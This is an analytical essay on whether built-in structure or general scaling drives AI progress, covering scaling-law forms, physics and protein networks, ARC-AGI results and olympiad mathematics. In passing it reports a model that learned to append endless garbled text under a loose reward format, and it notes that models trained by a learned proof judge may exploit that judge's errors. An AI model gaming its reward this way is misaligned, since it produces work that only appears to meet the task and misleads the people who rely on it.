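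## Experiments on built-in structure at scale, 2020 to 2026

Sutton's argument holds only if general methods gain more from each increase in compute than methods with more built-in structure. Since 2020, researchers have tested versions of this claim by training different kinds of neural networks at a range of sizes. In most of these tests, all the networks learn from examples but differ in what their designers fix in advance, such as the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy.

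### Offset, exponent and floor

A scaling law has the form error = floor + A × compute^(−α), so a better design can improve it in three ways. (A is the constant in this formula, not the efficiency of algorithms.)

A lower A is an offset, which reduces the error above the floor by the same proportion at every scale. Suppose α is 0.05, roughly the value for the language models of 2020, and the floor is negligible. If a new design has an A that is 10% lower, its error is 10% lower at the same compute. The old design needs about 8 times as much compute (0.9^(−1/0.05)) to reach that error, whatever the size of the network.

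The advantage of a higher exponent grows with compute. Suppose two designs do equally well at some amount of compute, but the exponent α is 0.05 for one and 0.055 for the other. When the design with the higher exponent gets x times that amount, the other needs x^1.1 times that amount to match it, so the compute multiplier is x^0.1. The multiplier is about 4 at a million times the original amount and about 16 at a trillion times.

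A lower floor can look like an offset at first. Suppose both designs have an α of 0.05 and start with an error 1 above their floors, which are 1.0 for the old design and 0.9 for the new one. The old design initially needs 8 times as much compute to match the new one, and the multiplier then grows very quickly. Once the new design's total error falls to 1.0, the old design cannot match it with any amount of compute.

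| Improvement | Multiplier at the start | At a million times the compute | At a trillion times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower by 10% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| α up from 0.05 to 0.055 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Floor down from 1.0 to 0.9 | 8 | 86 | about 26,000 |

A compute-centric forecast can easily account for an offset. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a multiplier of 8 moves the forecast date about 1.6 years earlier. The forecast can also account for a higher exponent if someone has measured it. In the example, each tenfold increase in compute counts for 10% more on a logarithmic scale, which shortens a 20-year wait from the crossing point to about 18 years.

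No amount of extra compute can substitute for a lower error floor. If a task requires an error between the floors of an old design and a new one, a forecast based on the old design should give no date for it, however fast compute grows. Someone who thinks AI progress depends on a new insight is in effect claiming that the error floor of present methods is too high.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) write that researchers commonly assume architecture changes only the offset of a scaling curve, and that theory, earlier scaling studies and Sutton's essay all support this assumption. It is hard to check over a short range of compute, because a curve approaching a floor looks much like one with a small exponent.

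### Convolution against transformers

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. Unlike a convolutional network, it has to learn almost everything about how neighbouring parts of a picture relate. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size.

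Vision transformers overtook convolutional networks when both were pretrained on Google's private collection of 300 million photographs. The best transformer then labelled 88.6% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter as much computing time to train. This fits Sutton's pattern, although growth in data mattered as well as growth in compute.

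In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind revisited the comparison with vision transformers by training modern convolutional networks on about four billion photographs, using amounts of compute that varied by a factor of more than 100. Their largest network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers trained with similar compute. At this scale, building in convolution made no noticeable difference to performance. Part of the transformer's lead in 2020 was probably due to comparison with an older convolutional design.

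Transformers have still largely displaced convolutional networks, as Sutton would expect, but the comparison between them weakens the usual explanation. Researchers may prefer transformers partly because the same design handles text and images, so they can train one network on both. The result also supports Sutton's emphasis on compute more than his warning about built-in knowledge, since both kinds of network improved steadily with more compute.

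In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures for language, at sizes from 15 million weights to 40 billion. The best architecture changed with scale, so a design that does best in a small experiment may not be the best at a larger size. The ordinary transformer improved most consistently as it grew, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. This supports Sutton only loosely, because several of the other designs were approximations of a transformer that used less compute and had no more knowledge of language built in.

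### Rotations that designers know exactly

Convolution's assumption about pictures is only approximately true, but some symmetries in physics are exact, which makes physics a cleaner test of built-in structure. A network is equivariant if rotating its input always rotates its output in the same way. An unconstrained network has to learn this behavior from examples, often with the help of data augmentation (here, training on randomly rotated copies).

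*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one. In each simulated scene, three to ten solid objects fell and collided, and the network had to predict where every part of their surfaces would be a moment later. The researchers could generate practically unlimited examples and trained both kinds of network with 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP.

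The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget. The scaling exponents were 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the ordinary transformer, with overlapping margins of error, so the clear benefit was a reduction in error by a roughly constant factor. At the ordinary transformer's exponent, halving the error takes about 13 times as much compute. If the central estimates were exact, the ordinary transformer would catch up at around 10^27 FLOP. That is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the experiment, and the margins are too wide to tell whether the curves meet.

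FLOP counts probably overstate the equivariant network's advantage. Its software used the chips less efficiently, and two runs with the same FLOP count could differ by as much as tenfold in training time, which would cancel most of that advantage. This is a small-scale example of Hooker's hardware lottery, and better software might remove the inefficiency.

The ordinary transformer also had a good deal of built-in knowledge. In both networks, half of the attention operated only within a single object, and the final step moved each object as a rigid whole. Brehmer and colleagues found in early tests that enforcing rigidity improved the results substantially. Their experiment therefore measures the value of adding one piece of built-in knowledge to several that both networks shared.

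Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a much larger effect when they trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Researchers can calculate these from quantum physics, but the calculation is slow, so they train networks to imitate it. The experiment used 34 million examples and four kinds of network, in all of which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours:

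| Network | What it builds in about geometry | Exponent α | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | nothing about rotation | 0.142 | 130 times as much |
| EGNN | arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | more detailed shapes that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 6 times |

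With a thousand times as much compute, the plain network's error falls to a little over a third of its starting value, and eSEN's to about a sixteenth. eSEN, which has more built-in structure, therefore gains more from each increase in compute, while Sutton's argument depends on the opposite. The pattern held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical chips instead of in FLOP.

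They also tried to teach the plain network about rotation without changing its design. In one test, they trained it on only 1% of the data, passing over the same examples a hundred times. The network began to memorise them. Adding rotated copies prevented this, but only restored the exponent to about 0.14, its value with plentiful data. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry also left the exponent for compute unchanged.

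The plain network may poorly represent general methods, however. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh wanted to include an ordinary transformer, but its training was unstable. The plain network they used instead got worse when they added layers, while the equivariant ones improved. Every network had to fit on a single chip. The four designs also differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, considers four atoms at a time, which may explain why it beat EGNN. Comparing versions of one design avoids this problem, and eSEN's exponent still rose when it used more detailed shapes.

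*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that networks without built-in rotational equivariance, trained on large datasets, matched the best equivariant ones in accuracy, sometimes after small changes to the evaluation procedure, and could run faster. This is hard to reconcile with such a large difference in exponents, which should have given equivariant networks an obvious lead on large datasets. Either the plain network in the earlier experiment was unusually weak, or the later comparison did not reach the scale at which the difference would show.

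The same study found that another constraint, conservation of energy, was harder to drop. The forces between atoms come from a potential energy that depends only on their arrangement, so a molecule that returns to its starting arrangement can't have gained energy from them. A network that predicts the forces directly may break this rule. Such networks often did worse in practical use than ones that obey it, even when they scored as well or better on test data. This is probably because a simulation repeats the prediction many thousands of times, so small violations can accumulate.

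In language, the transformer has less built-in structure than the LSTM, and its advantage grew with compute. In the force-field experiment, the advantage of more built-in structure grew. The amount of structure therefore can't determine the exponent alone. Whether the structure is right seems to matter more. An LSTM's running summary reflects a crude assumption about how people use language, while the symmetry of physical space remains correct however much data a network sees.

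### Proteins

DeepMind's AlphaFold now relies less on built-in structure in one respect, as Sutton would favor. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and its last stage has the geometry of rotation built in. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts the positions of atoms directly and learns about rotation from randomly rotated copies. Brehmer and colleagues note that researchers who build such models have reported no benefit from equivariance, the property of a model whose output rotates with its input.

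Dropping the special rules for chains of amino acids also made it easier for one network to handle DNA and drug molecules, so generality had practical value apart from accuracy. But AlphaFold 3 sometimes produces the mirror image of a molecule's correct structure, an error that a strict constraint would rule out. It also keeps a component that updates its representation of each pair of amino acids using the triangles they form with a third, which DeepMind chose because distances in space have to be consistent with one another.

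Other protein researchers have added structure back to networks that learn from amino-acid sequences, as language models learn from text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes how SaProt adds symbols for the protein's three-dimensional shape, while S-PLM pairs the sequence network with a separate network that processes the shape. These additions supply information that isn't explicit in the sequence, rather than a rule about geometry, so Sutton could accept them as better data.

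Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on tables, graphs, time series, proteins and other structured data, asking whether language models had replaced specialised designs. He concluded that specialised structure had moved to other parts of the system rather than disappeared. In one study he cites, researchers removed the language model from three well-known time-series forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. In another, writing the same graph as text in different ways changed a language model's accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

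A single person selected the papers, which makes the selection hard to check. The conclusion also applies only to language models used on other kinds of data, not to general methods as a whole. One of the strongest systems for tables, TabPFN, gets its inductive bias mainly from training on a huge variety of artificial tables, which is close to what Sutton recommends.

### Language models

Even within ordinary language-model training data, different domains may suit different designs. Each layer of a transformer passes numbers through a fixed curve, the activation function. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained this curve on a particular dataset, then froze it and used it in new models. They trained more than 6,000 models on seven datasets of English text, program code and school mathematics.

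The tuned curves improved results on all seven datasets, although only 128 numbers passed from the first stage of training to the second. Curves tuned on ordinary language worked reasonably well for mathematics. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code, and most did not transfer even between types of mathematical question. Tuning raised accuracy by 1.3% for a model trained on all question types and by 3.5% to 7.5% for models trained on a single type.

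These gains show that using a single general design sacrifices some performance. But they don't show that human knowledge is valuable, because nobody knew beforehand which curve would suit Python programs. A learning procedure found it, and that procedure is one of Sutton's "meta-methods" for discovering structure. The models had 40 to 120 million weights, which is tiny compared with GPT-3. Teney and colleagues leave open whether the gains would persist in larger models, and without that evidence we can't tell whether the tuned curves change the offset, the exponent or neither.

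In *Ring-Zero*, a study of much larger models, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) claim that scale can make human guidance unnecessary. They trained two pre-trained language models to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The models had 104 billion and one trillion weights, and neither received worked solutions written by people.

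On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the larger model averaged 89% after 3,600 training steps, and the smaller one averaged 72% after 5,200. The larger model uses about 8.5 times as many weights for each token, so its training used roughly six times as much compute, assuming the two models' answers were about equally long.

Tang and colleagues report that the smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to set out its reasoning in clear steps and check its own work, while the trillion-parameter model did both without it. They call this a validation of the bitter lesson, and Sutton's argument does predict something like it.

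However, the evidence doesn't fully support the claim. To save compute, the ablations, which changed or removed one component at a time, were all run on the smaller model, so they don't show whether the hand-designed reward would still have helped the larger one. Two sizes are also too few to fit a curve, so the larger model's higher score doesn't show a different exponent or floor.

A good deal of human design remained at both model sizes. Throughout training, the researchers rewarded the models for putting their reasoning and their answer between the right markers and then stopping. When they tried a looser format on the smaller model, it learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. They also raised the permitted answer length in stages. In the first stage, they penalised the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and training collapsed without this penalty.

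Pre-training had exposed both models to a huge amount of human reasoning. Tang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts missing from the pre-training text. The smaller model also reached 86% when they trained it on solutions from a model that had been through reinforcement learning. Much of its earlier shortfall therefore came from a lack of good examples, which it could learn from without growing larger.

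### Where built-in knowledge keeps its value

Built-in structure helps most consistently when data are scarce, as Welling expected in 2019. When Brehmer and colleagues held compute at 10^18 FLOP and reduced the number of different examples, the equivariant network's lead over the ordinary transformer grew. Training the transformer on rotated copies of the examples closed the gap after thousands of passes through the data. This augmentation takes extra computation, and it still requires someone to know that rotation leaves the physics unchanged, though that knowledge goes into the data instead of the network.

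Exact symmetries can remain useful even when data is plentiful, because only a false constraint sets a minimum error that more data can't reduce. For example, a network that treats every rotation of a picture as equivalent can't tell a 6 from a 9, however many digits it sees. But even a true constraint may make the network harder to program efficiently.

Slow verification is a different obstacle, because a program that learns by trial and error must check whether each attempt succeeded. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, calculate that a million checks take 12 days if each takes a second, but 114 years if each takes an hour. They argue that purely data-driven methods become impractical when checks take hours or weeks, as they do in much of chemistry, and that experts will then have to narrow the search.

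If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of M attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^M

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001, and the program has one day to find a solution. If each check takes a second, the program can make 86,400 attempts and is almost certain to succeed. If each check takes an hour, it can make only 24, and its chance of success is 2.4%. If expert advice raises p to 0.05, the chance of success in 24 attempts rises to 71%.

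Running a thousand of the hour-long checks at once would also make success almost certain, and would cut the 114 years to about six weeks. A company with enough chips can do this for software, but a chemist would need a thousand sets of equipment. Parallel checks also help less when each attempt has to build on the last result. When verification is slow, built-in knowledge therefore has the greatest advantage where people can't buy more checks or run them in parallel.

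Rozanov and colleagues tested whether expert advice helps language models write fast programs for graphics chips, using 100 tasks in which checking a program takes minutes. In one condition, the model revised its program after seeing the errors. In the other, it also received expert hints about the stage that had failed, such as compiling the program or getting the right output. The hints increased the share of correct programs for all six models, from 21% to 33% for the best model and from 2% to 12% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but made little difference to how fast the programs ran.

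However, the hints added almost nothing for models with extra training on code. Qwen3-Coder, a version of the second model with this training, wrote correct programs for 22% of the tasks without hints and 23% with them. It did much better without hints than the original model did with them. This result fits Sutton's pattern, although the task was chosen to show the opposite. The experiment also compared hints with no hints at only one speed of feedback, so it can't show that slow feedback made the hints useful, and the argument for slow verification rests mainly on the arithmetic.

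Old examples also become misleading when the rules of an environment change. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) calls the bitter lesson a "Stable Regime theorem", meaning that it holds for games and physics but fails in areas such as medicine and finance. In one of his tests, models predicted which patients would die, using data from 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019. He measured how often they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, a measure on which guessing would score 0.5.

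A neural network scored 0.954 on the period it was trained for and 0.760 on a later one. A simple statistical model, using a few measurements chosen by experts, stayed between 0.716 and 0.739 throughout. Lukas judges the simple model better because it was steadier, but the network's lowest score, 0.740, was slightly above the simple model's highest. Some of the network's decline may also be due to ordinary overfitting rather than changes in medicine. A hospital should distrust the 0.954, but it has little reason to prefer the simple model based on these figures.

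In a second test, on loans, a transformer's score fell by 0.039 as the economy changed, while the score of a simple model using eight expert-chosen measurements rose by 0.020. Lukas also compared 15 areas from published studies, an analysis he describes as exploratory. In 13 of them, his index of the area's stability was consistent with which kind of model performed better. He included only areas with published tests of how models perform when conditions change, which excluded language modelling, where large models clearly do well.

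His argument about the supply of data is stronger than his comparisons of models. If an intensive-care database gains 7,000 useful stays a year and each remains relevant for about three years, only some 21,000 are current at any time, however large the archive grows. Training a bigger network on the older records fits it more closely to practices that doctors have abandoned. Regular retraining helps, but new examples arrive only after practice has changed. In a scaling law fitted to future cases, this delay would appear as a floor on the error. Built-in knowledge can lower that floor only if it describes a relationship that lasts, as the one between a borrower's existing debts and the risk of default probably does.

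## Symbolic structure, abstract puzzles and mathematics, 2019 to 2026

Some critics of scaling think neural networks have an error floor in reasoning because they lack the right kind of structure. Gary Marcus and François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, each published an influential version of this argument within four months of each other. Abstract puzzles and olympiad mathematics have since been demanding tests of both versions.

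### Variables, rules and world models

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) describes a network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples, such as 0010 and 1010, are all even and so end in 0. A person soon sees that the output always equals the input, and copies 1111 correctly. A multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, typically outputs 1110, because each output digit has its own weights and the last digit was always 0 in training. The network fits the examples without learning the rule f(x) = x, in which x can stand for any number.

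This is a failure of that design, but the remedy needn't be symbolic. If the designers made the network use the same weights for every digit, as convolution does for every patch of an image, it could not treat the last digit differently. The network needs some inductive bias to get odd numbers right, but that bias could be a rule, shared weights or something learned from other problems.

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, lists three things he has considered indispensable since 2001:

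- variables, and operations that work on whatever value a variable has
- structured representations, so that "horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" have different meanings
- a way to keep records of individuals separate from knowledge about kinds.

In 2020 Marcus also called for systems to have an explicit model of the world that they update as events occur. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had none. When asked to continue a story in which someone left clothes at a dry cleaner's, its answer for where the clothes were was "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, its total was seventeen. Marcus predicted that systems without explicit world models would "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right and failing unpredictably on others.

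Later language models easily answer questions like the one about the frogs, so those failures didn't reflect a limit of language models. Marcus's broader prediction that the models would be unreliable is harder to test, because he didn't say how rare errors would have to become to prove him wrong.

There is better evidence that symbolic parts save data. The researcher Jiayuan Mao builds systems that answer questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one, using a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), reprinted from *Nature*, she says that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her system needs a tenth as many, and with a hundredth it still reaches 92%. As in the physics experiments, this saving matters most when examples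 are scarce.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience)

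Priors are what a system knows before it starts a task. If two programs begin with the same priors and reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needed ten practice games is more intelligent than the one that needed ten thousand. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that it is one sign of it.

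Chollet's formula for intelligence does not include compute. He treated computational efficiency as a separate measure that researchers could also use. A system that learned a rule from three examples through an enormous amount of computation would therefore score well by his definition, and it would also fit Sutton's advice. But Chollet argued that general AI systems should have hard-coded versions of the assumptions people seem to be born with about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry, whereas Sutton had named space and objects among the things designers should leave out.

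### One puzzle

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, then a new input grid. The solver gets three tries to produce its output grid exactly.

In one puzzle, each input contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them. In the output, the red shape has moved in a straight line until it touches the blue one. The distance and direction differ between examples, so "move red three squares to the right" might fit one pair but fail on the next. A solver has to treat the coloured squares as two objects, notice that only one moves, and work out what makes it stop.

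Chollet suggested solving ARC by program search. Researchers would write a language of basic operations, such as finding objects and moving them until they touch something, and a computer would try combinations until one reproduced all of a puzzle's examples. A language with 100 operations has 10^8 four-step programs and 10^12 six-step programs. Each extra step makes the search 100 times larger. If compute per dollar doubled every 18 months, it would take about ten years for the larger search to cost what the smaller one costs now. If a trained model could narrow the choice to five operations at each step, only 15,625 six-step programs would remain to be tried.

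As far as Chollet knew, no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could approach ARC. He called his broader claims about the test highly speculative and warned that it might have unintelligent shortcuts.

### From hand-built search to o3

Johan Sonmar Wind won the first ARC contest, in 2020, with essentially the method Chollet had suggested. He wrote 142 functions for transforming grids, and his program searched for combinations that fitted the examples. It solved about 21% of the private puzzles. GPT-3 solved none when given the puzzles directly, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, solved about 5%. Four years of making language models larger had barely helped, as Chollet would have expected.

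In mid-2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of the public evaluation puzzles. The model's general knowledge of programming replaced the 142 handwritten functions, while an ordinary Python interpreter checked the programs.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. With 172 times as much compute it scored 87.5%, which roughly halved its errors. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. Chollet accepted the result as a real advance, and guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning much as a program search tries out programs. OpenAI did not publish enough about the model for anyone to check his guess.

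A straight line through the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4o would have put a score of 85% more than sixty years away. OpenAI passed that score seven months after releasing GPT-4o. Chollet was right that the language models of 2019 needed more than extra training, but the missing method arrived quickly, and it worked by using more computation on each puzzle. Neither his argument nor a trend in training compute would have predicted the date.

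Two neural networks from 2025 did fairly well on ARC with very little compute. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights, and the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, has 7 million, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Both repeatedly revise a draft answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the smaller network solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025. These networks are awkward examples for advocates of scale, because they are tiny, and for advocates of symbolic structure, because they contain no explicit rules. Their designers did supply some knowledge by training them on many recoloured, rotated and reflected copies of each puzzle. The networks can solve only the kind of puzzle they were trained on.

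### The later rises

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0% in May 2025. The best entry in that year's contest, which strictly limited compute, reached 24% on the private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). By July 2026 the best score on the benchmark was 92.5%.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, concluded that high scores required representations built from reusable parts. Its evidence was the success of systems that combined program search with test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each puzzle before answering. Within four months, general-purpose models exceeded 90%. These models may do something equivalent internally, but people didn't have to build a special program search for them. The survey also found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in cost, so accuracy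 alone is a poor measure of efficiency.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) explains the scoring. For each level a player completes,

score = (human actions / AI actions)^2, up to a maximum of 1

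If a person needs 10 actions, a program that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The formula is designed to penalise programs that try everything.

The best score at release was 0.50%, according to revised figures from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% when allowed to use OpenAI's own methods for managing its memory. Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that its own launch coverage had done so too, and gave 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

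ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. But according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra, with its memory methods switched on, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a trained network can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience inside a game.

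Chollet's definition, though, also counts experience before the game, which the score leaves out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. OpenAI had the same opportunity with Astra, so some of Astra's efficiency may also come from training on similar games.

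*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the further possibility that ARC measures aptitude for only one class of puzzle. ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic and closed-ended, and does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Marcus objected in 2020 that all of Sutton's examples came from closed-ended domains, and the same objection could apply to these games.

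### The gap between harnesses

A harness is the software that passes each state of the game to the model and returns the model's move. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of a long history. Astra's scores depended heavily on which one it used:

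| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference when Astra had the adapter. Without it, Astra probably had to spend much of its reasoning rediscovering what it had already learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced a sixth as much output.

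People designed the adapter, so the gap shows that human engineering can matter a great deal when model size is fixed. Extra computation can't explain the gap, since the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the tests that Astra solved both with and without it. But the adapter contains no rules about the games, and memory management is a general method in Sutton's sense, so the gap provides little evidence about the value of built-in knowledge.

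Harnesses that contain such knowledge have transferred badly. An earlier Claude model with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as he explained in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One of the winning entries in a 2026 contest on the same games did best with all its extra machinery switched off, according to ARC Prize's (2026) announcement.

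It is also unclear from the gap whether Astra reasons with symbols, because nobody outside OpenAI can read its hidden reasoning. Its visible notes do look symbolic. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of coloured mechanisms in a fixed order. Other notes recorded the player's position, the rules and unfinished plans. This is close to the explicit, updated world model that Marcus wanted. It is also close to the special-purpose language that Chollet had expected, though he expected researchers to write it, and Astra devised its notation while playing. Someone could test whether Astra relies on the notes by altering one and checking whether its next moves change to match.

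### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems, each worth seven points, and requires full proofs. In January 2024 DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine uses fixed rules to derive facts about a diagram. If it cannot complete a proof, the language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine tries again.

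The engine solved 14 of 30 past geometry problems by itself, 18 with handwritten rules for adding points and lines, and 25 when the language model suggested what to add. The engine was the same each time, so this is fairly clean evidence that learned guidance worked better than handwritten guidance. But the system still relied on handwritten rules for every deduction.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, from July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It trains much as AlphaZero did, by attempting many proofs and learning from the ones that Lean verifies. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some proofs took up to three days, whereas contestants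 get nine hours in total.

In 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the olympiad problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. Each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI said its model used no tools. Google gave its model some human guidance by training it on selected solutions and providing general hints about olympiad problems. Solving one more problem than in 2024 is weak evidence of progress, because the problems were different. The larger change was that a general language model could solve them without a translator or a symbolic engine.

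Formal systems had improved too. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that combines informal reasoning with Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. Natural-language systems had therefore caught up with formal ones on this test but had not clearly passed them.

Proof checkers remain useful because a wrong proof in English can look convincing, and finding the mistake may take an expert days. Once a proof passes a checker such as Lean, people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle turned it into a proof that Lean verified. By July OpenAI had credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines.

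A checker also helps in training, since it can mark millions of attempts without human graders. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to judge proofs written in ordinary language, as a more general substitute for a checker. This works for mathematics that nobody has formalised, but a learned judge can make mistakes, and the model it trains may learn to exploit them.

### Two readings of the same systems

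On one reading, general learning has overtaken hand-built structure again, as it did in chess and Go. Models that had learned to program outperformed Wind's grid functions, and the olympiad models of 2025 worked without AlphaGeometry's rules. Sutton still held this view in November 2025, when he told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, more handmade element was "probably a mistake".

Marcus holds that the field adopted the symbolic parts he had asked for. GPT-2 was a pure neural network, but o3 can call a Python interpreter, and xAI's Grok 4 did much better on a difficult exam when it could use tools. He quotes Chollet as saying that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with a symbolic system, and that AlphaGo was too. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus makes the same case about Claude Code,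 Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code includes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which he compares to classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because of this structure, not scaling.

The leaked code doesn't establish that. Almost all software contains branches, and measuring their effect would require running the same model without them and an older model with them. ARC-AGI-3 offers a comparison of this sort. On the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and changing the harness then raised it to 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's descriptions, neither harness lets the model run code, and Astra could do so only in a separate test. Together with OpenAI's olympiad result, this suggests that a model can do very well at abstract reasoning without symbolic tools at the time of use.

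Tools can still be useful even when a network understands a problem. Marcus cites an Apple experiment in which language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, when they had to manage eight rings without writing code. The shortest solution takes 255 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 0.99^255, or about 8%, chance of completing them all. At 99.9% per move, the chance is 77%. A short Python program makes every move correctly and uses almost no compute, so developers have a good reason to supply an interpreter whatever they think about reasoning.

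Much of the disagreement is about what to count:

| Component | Who designed it | Symbolic in Marcus's sense? | Against Sutton's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's 142 grid functions | a person, for ARC | Yes | Yes |
| Python interpreter | people, for any program | Yes | No, it contains nothing about the task |
| Lean's proof checker | people, for mathematics | Yes | Hardly, since it acts like the rules of Go |
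| Astra's shorthand | the model, during play | Probably | No |

Marcus's claim that good reasoning uses symbols is compatible with Sutton's claim that people shouldn't design them for each domain. Marcus partly accepts Sutton's point. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he praises a hybrid planning system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, but notes that its makers built it for one purpose. He would prefer a general system that works out what structure each task needs.

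### A result that would separate them

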